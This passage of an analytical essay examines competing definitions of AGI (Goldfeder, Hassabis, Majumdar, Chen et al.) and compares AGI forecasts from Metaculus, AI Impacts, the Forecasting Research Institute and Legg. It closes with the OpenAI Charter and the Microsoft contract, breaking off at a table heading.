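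The theorem therefore proves that every learner needs some assumption about its world. It doesn't rule out a single system that can learn all the tasks people do, because those tasks all come from the same world.

Goldfeder and colleagues also put the point in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite supply among infinitely many tasks has nothing left for each. But this assumes that the system learns every task separately. They acknowledge elsewhere that learning tasks together can help when they have something in common, although it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. People also do only finitely many tasks, each with the modest energy supply of a human brain.

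Goldfeder and colleagues' slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. This may well be good engineering advice. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, succeeded because its designers concentrated on that problem. But Goldfeder and colleagues also suggest combining specialists into larger systems. A system with one component for proteins, another for laundry and many more for other jobs could satisfy Morris and colleagues, who grade what a system does, regardless of how its parts are arranged. The "not feasible" verdict on Morris and colleagues' definition therefore fails. Strong performance in every computable environment would indeed not be feasible, but Legg and Hutter never demanded it, since they proposed a scale with no pass mark.

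### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast the system learns new skills.

Their proposal has trouble meeting their own conditions. They say they haven't defined "useful" and leave that to others. To check that a system can exceed humans at *any* human task, an examiner would need the same ever-growing list of tasks that they criticize OpenAI's definition for requiring. They also object to using human performance as a benchmark, but their definition requires the system to exceed it.

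Learning speed is also hard to interpret, because a system will appear to learn a skill very quickly if its developer has already built in most of it. Goldfeder and colleagues say their idea is closest to Chollet's, but unlike his formula, it does not adjust for built-in knowledge. Their measure therefore works only if examiners can tell which skills are new to the system.

### Hassabis's answer

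Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but wrote that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the idealized computers of mathematical theory. In principle, such a machine can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

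Neither argument settles much. A 1980s home computer is also roughly a Turing machine, since it can run any program that fits in its memory, but someone has to write the program. Being able to run a solution is different from being able to find one. Counting functions is no more informative, because nearly all possible functions are patternless tables that any learner, human or artificial, could only memorize.

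Hassabis's better argument was that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent chess and the Boeing 747. Evolution had not prepared anyone to design aircraft, so this is evidence of the ability that the definition by unfamiliar tasks describes. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people adapt extremely well, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If that range includes designing a jet, it is wide enough to call people general in the ordinary sense.

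### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

*The Relativity of AGI*, a paper from January 2026 by Angshul Majumdar, also attacks the idea of generality in the abstract. Majumdar argues that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker says which tasks the system will face, and how often. He writes the complete claim as

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

where

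- $A$ is the system;
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of possible tasks;
- $\mu$ is the mix, meaning the probability of meeting each task;
- $\Pi$ is the rule for scoring performance;
- $B$ is the budget of time, memory, computing power, practice and tools.

To qualify, a system has to meet nine conditions, which include learning within a task, carrying skills over to new tasks and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The condition that matters most for his argument is breadth:

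$$\Pr_{\tau \sim \mu}\big[\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big] \ \ge\ 1 - \delta$$

The system must reach the pass mark $\theta$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on a task $\tau$ drawn at random from the mix. Here $\delta$ is the highest failure rate the definition allows.

Majumdar first shows that whether a system passes depends on the mix of tasks. He imagines two mixes, one made up entirely of a task the system does well and the other entirely of a task it does badly. The system passes on the first and fails on the second. This is correct, but a single task is a strange test of breadth. The formal conditions don't require a varied mix, so whoever uses the definition has to choose a varied one.

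**Fragility.** His next result is that a small change in the mix can cost a system its status. Suppose the definition tolerates a failure rate of 5 per cent, and the system fails 1 per cent of the present mix. Pick any task that it fails, and let that task replace a share $\eta$ of the mix. The new failure rate is

$$0.01\,(1-\eta) + \eta$$

which passes 5 per cent once $\eta$ is slightly above 4 per cent. The system no longer qualifies, although nearly 96 per cent of the mix is as before and the system itself hasn't changed at all.

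Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but his proof covers only changes larger than the tolerated failure rate. In the example, the change would have to be at least about 4 per cent. If the system had already been failing 4.9 per cent of its tasks, a change of about 0.1 per cent would be enough. Tiny changes therefore matter only to a system that barely passes. A related theorem, on robustness to changes in the tasks themselves, has a similar flaw, because its last step works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

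**Undecidability.** Majumdar also argues that no computer program can reliably certify AGI. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties that depend only on what programs do, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can examine the code of every other program and always determine correctly whether it has the property. Majumdar applies the theorem to AGI because his definition depends only on behaviour, and some programs would meet it while others wouldn't. He concludes that an AI system couldn't reliably certify itself or an improved successor, and he calls plans for self-improvement that depend on such certificates ill-posed.

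The weak point in Majumdar's argument is that he doesn't show that Rice's theorem still applies to systems with a fixed time limit. The theorem is about programs in general, including ones that never stop, and a certifier can't always tell whether a program that has run for a long time will ever finish. Majumdar's systems must stop when they reach the limit. If the list of tasks is also finite, an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them and count the passes.

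Nobody needs a certifier that is right about every conceivable program. An examiner can judge one system by testing it on tasks drawn at random from an agreed mix. If the system's failure rate were 1 per cent or higher, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. Such a run would be good evidence of breadth, but only for that mix. Majumdar's argument holds only on the point that people have to agree on the mix first, and public claims about AGI almost never state one.

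### The case that AGI has arrived

In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reach the opposite conclusion. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, and then remove requirements that no person meets. According to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California San Diego, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of humans.

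Next they ask how people recognize intelligence in each other. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head. People go by conversation, behaviour and solved problems, and Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to machines. They sort the evidence into three levels:

- ordinary conversation and basic literacy, as in the Turing test, where a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which;
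- expert work, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

Chen and colleagues think that current language models have reached the first two levels. In a 2025 experiment at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. Chen and colleagues argue that, since most people never reach the expert level, it would be unfair to credit people with general intelligence and deny it to the models.

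Chen and colleagues start by assuming that humans have general intelligence. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thought this was the important step. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence, which is close to LeCun's, as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That is reasonable if "general" has its everyday meaning, but it doesn't answer LeCun.

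A bigger problem is that the later part of the argument doesn't show that every gap is harmless. No person can do everything, so a few gaps can't disqualify a machine. But while individuals lack different skills, nearly all healthy adults can remember what someone told them yesterday, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories on the Hendrycks battery. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compared such deficits to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and said that people can have them and still be generally intelligent. He may be right about intelligence, but someone who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most jobs, and the definition that Chen and colleagues started from requires the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks.

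The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A language model might have general intelligence, as Duffy's patient does, without matching people across the range of tasks that most definitions of AGI require.

### Learning, bodies and look-up tables

Chen and colleagues also respond to the objection that children learn from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of text. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but under Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. The example therefore assumes that the speed of learning has no bearing on intelligence, which Chollet denies.

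The answer also does not address unfamiliar tasks. Olympiad problems and doctoral-level questions resemble large amounts of published material, so success on them is weak evidence about tasks that nobody prepared the model for. ARC-AGI-3 came out the month after the *Nature* comment, and the best language model scored half a per cent. If AGI is defined as matching humans on unfamiliar tasks, the claim in February 2026 that it had arrived was premature, whether or not the September claims for Astra were correct.

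Another dispute is whether general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues think that requiring one is biased, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that their definition is based on what humans can do, and that controlling one's movements is a core human cognitive ability, so the alien might be intelligent without meeting the definition. Will Conner added that Hawking is a poor analogy for a disembodied mind because he had a body and pursued goals of his own.

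The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical tasks can be separated at all. In some work they are hard to separate. A nurse repositioning a patient, for example, judges pain and balance while lifting. In other work, such as bookkeeping, the physical part hardly matters. A definition can therefore leave out physical ability if it specifies the work it covers, but the phrase "cognitive tasks" alone leaves it unclear whether the nurse's work is included.

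The philosopher Tim Maudlin criticised the reliance on behaviour to judge intelligence. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could give a sensible answer to anything a judge might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table would be impossibly large, but that doesn't affect his point that good answers don't by themselves amount to intelligence. When a person answers well, the listener also knows that a human brain produced the answer without help, and Maudlin thinks the listener is right to take that into account.

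His argument defeats any definition based only on answers. It is weaker against a definition that requires unfamiliar tasks, because whoever filled in the table prepared it for every question it can answer. But to apply that requirement, examiners need to know how a system acquired its answers, which they can't learn from its behaviour alone.

### When a vague boundary matters

Chen and colleagues concede that no sharp line separates systems that are generally intelligent from those that aren't, but reply that people can still recognize clear cases. For example, a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving similarly argues that a vague boundary causes problems only for systems near it. Majumdar's fragility theorem, once corrected, supports this, because slightly changing the mix of tasks can reverse a system's result only if the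 system is already close to the pass mark.

Systems are now close enough for the vagueness to cause trouble. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thinks they still lack the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs. Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026, less than a month before the *Nature* comment, that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. Hassabis and Chen's group agree that humans are generally intelligent, and were judging the same generation of models.

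Such disagreements are more likely when abilities are uneven, because a modest change in their weights can reverse the overall verdict even when no single ability is near the threshold.

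## AGI as a question for forecasters

A forecast is only useful if people can later tell whether it came true. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months in his annual *State of AI Report*, and the last was "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) points out that Benaich did not define AGI. Benaich usually grades himself strictly. He rated two of his ten predictions from the previous year right, five partly right and three wrong, and counted every condition when a prediction had several, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

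### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts into a community median, attaches written conditions to its questions. It has two well-known questions about AGI. Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. It now concerns "weakly general" AI, but an older version of the page, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, called the same threshold simply AGI. The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which begins with a much tougher Turing test.

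| Question | Condition | Does it test unfamiliar tasks? | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Partly, since judges choose the questions | The contest has closed |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd sentences | No | Easy |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Hardly | Easy to pass, hard to verify |
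| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Yes, if the game is new to the system | The game is famous |
| First general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine | Yes, if judges invent new problems | Still demanding |
| First general | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | Partly | Still demanding |
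| First general | Average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject | No | Mostly easy |
| First general | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Hardly | The problems have been public since 2021 |

A Winograd sentence contains an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the solver has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Language models were answering about 90 per cent of the original set correctly around the time the question opened.

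The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges chatted with programs and people. Its organizers last held it in 2019 and never awarded the silver medal. GPT-4.5 convinced most judges in the 2025 experiment that it was human, but someone would still have to decide whether that experiment was "of the type" the forecasting question requires.

The SAT condition has a different problem. It sets a limit of ten SAT exams in the training data to prevent contamination, but hardly any developer that trains on a large part of the internet could show that it had kept to that limit. The exam itself is no obstacle, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks battery.

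The *Montezuma's Revenge* condition comes closest to testing skill-acquisition efficiency, because it limits how much the system may practise. In Chollet's terms, it restricts experience but not priors. The game dates from 1984, so a language model has probably been trained on descriptions of its rooms. An unpublished game like those in ARC-AGI-3 would be a better test.

The long Turing test is the harder question's best test of unfamiliar tasks, since a judge can make up a puzzle on the spot. But the system must also pass for a person, so it could fail by solving the puzzle much faster than a person could. The model car condition adds a physical skill that Hendrycks and colleagues and DeepMind's levels both leave out.

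The human baselines differ too. The conditions for weakly general AI are supposed to be easy for "a typical college-educated human", although one of them is a 75th-percentile SAT score, which by definition only about a quarter of students reach. The harder question requires only that at least some humans can meet each condition.

Both questions require a single, unified system, so a bundle of separate specialized systems would not count. A public demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developer can settle either question. If people disagree about the easier question, its author and two AI experts he chooses vote. Greg Brockman's remark about Astra was not enough, because he said nothing about these conditions.

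A system might meet all the conditions of Metaculus' harder question and still not convince people that it is an AGI. The creator of the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worried that a model unable to develop new capabilities for itself could meet them. Traders in this very small market put the chance that the question is too weak at 76 per cent.

### What the community dates measure

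On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus community's median forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for the first general AI. The middle half of the probability ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the first general AI.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
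| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In August 2025, Metaculus members expected weakly general AI in April 2027. By June 2026, the median forecast had moved fourteen months later, to June 2028, although models had improved a great deal in that time. One possible explanation is that members were partly forecasting when someone would run and report these particular tests. An earlier median forecast, 18 October 2025, had passed without a result. In a related Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

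In October 2026, members' forecasts put a quarter of the probability before 23 September, the lower end of the range, although that date was already a month in the past. Some members may have thought that an existing model would turn out to qualify, since the official date is the day someone first describes the qualifying system in public, even if the verdict comes later. Others may not have updated old forecasts.

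A third Metaculus question shows that these milestones may not arrive in the order their names suggest. Its forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI. If weak AGI arrives in September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. The comparison is crude because it adds medians from questions that different people answered. But the conditions for "general" AI also allow this order, since they include building a model car and a superintelligence could arrive without a robot to do that.

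### Sixty-nine years apart in one survey

The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences about when machines will match human workers, which it defines in two ways. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

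In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six venues. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, with six co-authors, later published the peer-reviewed version. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

The two dates come from different respondents to the same survey. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the two definitions, so the groups should have held similar views about AI on average. This makes the 69-year gap very hard to attribute to one group being more optimistic.

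The 69-year gap is also hard to explain from the definitions. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up any occupation, so full automation of labour should be possible at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition of full automation requires only that someone *could* build the machines, so a respondent who allowed time for employers to adopt them was answering a different question.

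Some respondents may have done that. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind a nurse or a plumber, while "task" suggests something short and well specified. AI Impacts asked the occupation group to estimate dates for particular jobs before asking about all occupations, which may have drawn attention to the difficult ones.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave some people a year and asked for the probability, and gave others a probability and asked for the year. According to Sarma and colleagues, such changes of framing can shift the forecast date for a single definition by 10 to 15 years, although a consistent forecaster would give compatible answers either way.

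AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the task and occupation answers into one forecast and shows the range covering the middle half of respondents. This gives a fairer picture of the disagreement than the 2047 date alone, but pooling doesn't show which wording people understood correctly.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042, and that for automating all occupations was 2098. The gap had shrunk to 56 years, but the survey's organizers still could not fully explain it. They suggested that differences in definition and in how they asked the questions might account for part of it.

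Responses came from about 10 per cent of the 19,874 invited addresses, and the analysis covered 1,580 people. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate every 2025 and 2026 model, so the 2042 forecast isn't a good guide to what researchers thought in late 2026.

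### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI, with a definition much more detailed than most. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these conditions for a commercially available system:

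- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The first condition uses the same percentile as the "expert" grade in DeepMind's levels. Like other definitions based on paid work, this one doesn't single out unfamiliar tasks.

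The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80 per cent. The institute also asked for the year in which this would happen, assuming that it happens before 2100. The median expert gave 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

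Taken together, the experts' two median answers imply that AGI becomes as likely as not some years after 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the overall probability by 2050 at $0.8 \times 0.5$, or 40 per cent. For the overall probability to reach 50 per cent, the conditional probability has to reach $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5 per cent. That is halfway between the 50 and 75 per cent points, so it happens in about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

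Panelists are also predicting what other panelists will say. An expert might think that AGI will exist in 2040 but that her colleagues will argue about it until 2045. The institute had to correct an earlier report over this kind of wording. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the report had presented the share of panelists whom experts expected to choose a particular scenario as a plain probability.

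The panel's short-term forecasts were probably too cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR, which measures AI systems this way, put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is only a weak reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, since progress on measurable tasks may not carry over to every occupation.

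### Legg's 2028 and Hassabis's moving date

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a much earlier date from Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to create new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

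Legg would first give the system a broad set of typical human cognitive tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people would get full access to it and spend months looking for something it couldn't do. The search tests performance on unfamiliar tasks better than most of Metaculus's conditions do, because the developer can't prepare for tasks the teams haven't invented yet. Legg's test resembles Chollet's criterion that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, but it has a time limit.

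According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg said in September 2026 that he was still "comfortable" with a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, and that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. He first published a 2028 forecast on his blog in 2011, according to IT之家's 2023 report *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. The date has hardly moved in fifteen years, but it isn't clear that the threshold has stayed the same, because the 2023 report concerned human-level AI in general and the current forecast covers only the minimal kind.

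Demis Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved much closer during 2026. In January he put AGI five to ten years away, and defined it as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including Einstein's creativity and the physical skill of an elite athlete. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasted this with Hassabis's statement a few months later of "2030 plus or minus a year". By October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Hassabis said he was "updating nearer and nearer", which suggests he had changed his mind about progress. He still referred to the full range of human cognitive abilities, but it is unclear whether he still required the physical skill.

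### Definitions or views about progress?

The dates above run from 2027 to 2116. Comparisons in which only one thing changes give some idea of how much each factor contributes.

| What changes | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Tasks or occupations, 2023 survey | 69 years |
| Wording | Tasks or occupations, December 2024 survey | 56 years |
| Form of question | Same definition, different framing | 10–15 years |
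| Definition | Legg's minimal and full AGI | 3–6 years |
| Definition | Metaculus's two questions, October 2026 | About 3 years |
| Year of survey | High-level machine intelligence, 2016 and 2024 | 19 years |

The wording of a survey question can change forecasts more than years of progress in AI do. Between 2016 and December 2024, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2042. That 19-year shift is less than a third of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations in the 2023 survey. Some of the shift may not reflect a change of view, because AI Impacts also changed which conferences it drew researchers from.

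People disagree about AGI even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. This is close to the definition by unfamiliar tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The sample was small, and respondents may have had different ideas of what counts as a well-trained person or an untrained task.

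The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a date of 2050, eight years later than the 2042 given by the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and answered more than a year after them. Differences in definition cannot by themselves explain the later date, because the panel's definition is easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows failures on a tenth of tasks and permits a cost five times that of human labour. The panel may have been more sceptical, or it may have allowed time for commercial release and for colleagues to agree. The surveys also differ in participants, date and format, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Nor can anyone tell what accounts for the gap between Legg's 2028 and the panel's 2050, since the two forecasts used different definitions.

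The spread can't be divided into percentages for definitions and for views about progress, because the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose one definition of AGI requires ten more technical advances than another. A forecaster who expects an advance every four months puts the two dates a little over three years apart, while one who expects an advance every five years puts them fifty years apart. Legg and the forecasters on Metaculus expect rapid progress, which may be why the choice of definition changes their dates by only a few years. A better study would randomly assign each member of a single panel Metaculus's conditions, Legg's or the institute's, and ask everyone for a forecast in the same form.

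### Planning by a date

A labour ministry that wants a retraining scheme ready five years before AGI would have until 2037 if it used the 2042 date, or until 2093 if it used the 2098 date from the same survey. Under the October median for Metaculus's easier question, the deadline would have been 2022.

The ministry can avoid some of this by choosing a forecast whose conditions match the decision. For retraining, the institute's conditions on office work and running costs matter far more than whether a system can explore *Montezuma's Revenge*. Even then, the median is a poor deadline, because the event has an even chance of coming earlier. On the institute's figures, the overall chance by 2039 is about 20 per cent, which is high enough to prepare for.

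Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several plausible scenarios and to set observable triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Workforce policy could respond to measured job losses and productivity, and safety measures could respond to specific dangerous capabilities. Officials could do all of this without agreeing on whether a system is an AGI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is much more alarmed and thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility. He still rejects both plans that assume it will take longer and plans that fail if it does.

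A timetable tied to a forecast also changes whenever the forecast does. A government that tied its timetable to Metaculus's easier question would have moved it fourteen months later between August 2025 and June 2026, then almost ten months earlier by October.

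## The OpenAI Charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI attached consequences to the term "AGI" in two places. In its April 2018 Charter, it promised to help a rival that came close to AGI first. In its contracts with Microsoft, from 2019 onwards, AGI set the limit on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

### A definition based on paid work

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) traced this wording back to at least March 2019 in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and it was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

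A system could meet this definition and still be bad at unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a developer collects years of records from accountants, translators, insurance clerks and several hundred other occupations, and trains a system to do each job better than people do, without supervision. If those occupations make up most paid work, the system is an AGI under the Charter. Then a client asks it to run a new kind of auction. A competent office worker would read the rules and manage after a morning's practice, but the system fails until its developer has gathered thousands of examples.

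A system could also match humans on unfamiliar tasks, at least those that don't need a body, without being an AGI under the Charter. Suppose it learns any new office task exactly as fast and as well as an average adult. After a year of practice, it keeps accounts only about as well as an average bookkeeper, and it does nothing until someone gives it a task. The Charter requires an AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans at most paid work, and this system meets neither requirement.

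The word "most" is also ambiguous. In an economy where 60 workers earn $20,000 a year and 40 earn $60,000, a system that outperforms all of the first group and none of the second covers 60 per cent of the workers but only a third of the wages ($1.2 million of $3.6 million). It meets the definition only if "most" refers to workers rather than pay. The answer can also change over time, because work that machines do cheaply may lose much of its economic value, leaving the jobs that people still do as a larger share of the total. Some forecasters avoid this by counting only jobs that existed in 2025, as Aguilera Briones notes, but OpenAI did not fix a list of jobs. It also wrote "systems" in the plural, so a collection of specialized programs might qualify, whereas Metaculus requires a single unified system.

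After Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to Astra, Business Standard compared the model with the Charter's definition. It concluded that Astra had come closer to the required autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can use a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol had needed 75 minutes for each task and scored 65.7 per cent. Astra raised the score to 72.6 per cent and cut the time to about 40 minutes. This is clear progress, but the scores don't show whether Astra meets the Charter's requirement of doing the work better than the people employed to do it.

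### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but suggested that the promise would typically apply once the rival was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

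The promise sensibly takes effect before AGI exists, because help with safety would be much less useful afterwards. It therefore depends on a forecast, and forecasts of AGI vary widely. Someone at OpenAI could have cited Shane Legg's 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 as a reason to apply the promise to Google DeepMind. A colleague could have objected that Legg was forecasting when anyone, not just Google DeepMind, would build AGI, that he used a less demanding definition, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AGI around 2050.

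OpenAI did not name anyone to settle such an argument. In practice, it would have to decide for itself whether a rival was close to AGI, whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, and what help to offer. The rival would also have to accept the help. The Charter gives outsiders no procedure for requiring OpenAI to act.

OpenAI nevertheless presented the promise as a real safeguard. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

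OpenAI has never announced an agreement under this promise, and it is unclear whether the promise still stands. OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn it, but no longer gives it much prominence. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI's work without defining AGI or mentioning stepping aside for another project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, went a little too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because Altman did not write that the principles replaced the Charter, which was still online two months later with the promise in it. But when OpenAI (2026) published its public policy agenda in June, it named the five new principles as its guide.

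In his principles, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This covers more partners than the Charter's promise to stop competing did, and could include a joint pause. However, expecting to collaborate is weaker than promising to stop competing, and Altman gave no condition, even an approximate one, for when collaboration would begin. He also promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, but did not explain why the Charter's promise was missing.

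### What Microsoft stood to lose

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Limiting the licenses to pre-AGI technologies was consistent with OpenAI's mission, since a company that wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity had reason not to give one investor exclusive control of it.

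Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison describes a clause that would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Elon Musk's 2024 complaint against OpenAI, which the magazine Reason reproduced, describes a licence that didn't extend to AGI, which would have let Microsoft keep the older models. The companies never published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate. According to the complaint, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI for the purposes of the licence.

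This arrangement was risky for Microsoft because OpenAI could end or limit Microsoft's rights by declaring that a vague condition had been met. A later agreement seems to have reduced the risk. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, an undisclosed 2023 agreement specified that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which was about $100 billion.

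The figure makes sense as protection for investors. OpenAI had capped their returns, and under this condition it couldn't use AGI as grounds to cut off Microsoft until its technology could earn enough to pay those returns in full. But it is a strange definition of general intelligence. A system that only designed very profitable drugs could meet it, while one that could do any job might not, because competitors had driven down its price. The reported condition also required only the ability to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to estimate future earnings.

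### The expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business and Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 per cent. Under the new terms, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The companies amended the agreement again six months later (OpenAI, 2026).

| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
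|---|---|---|
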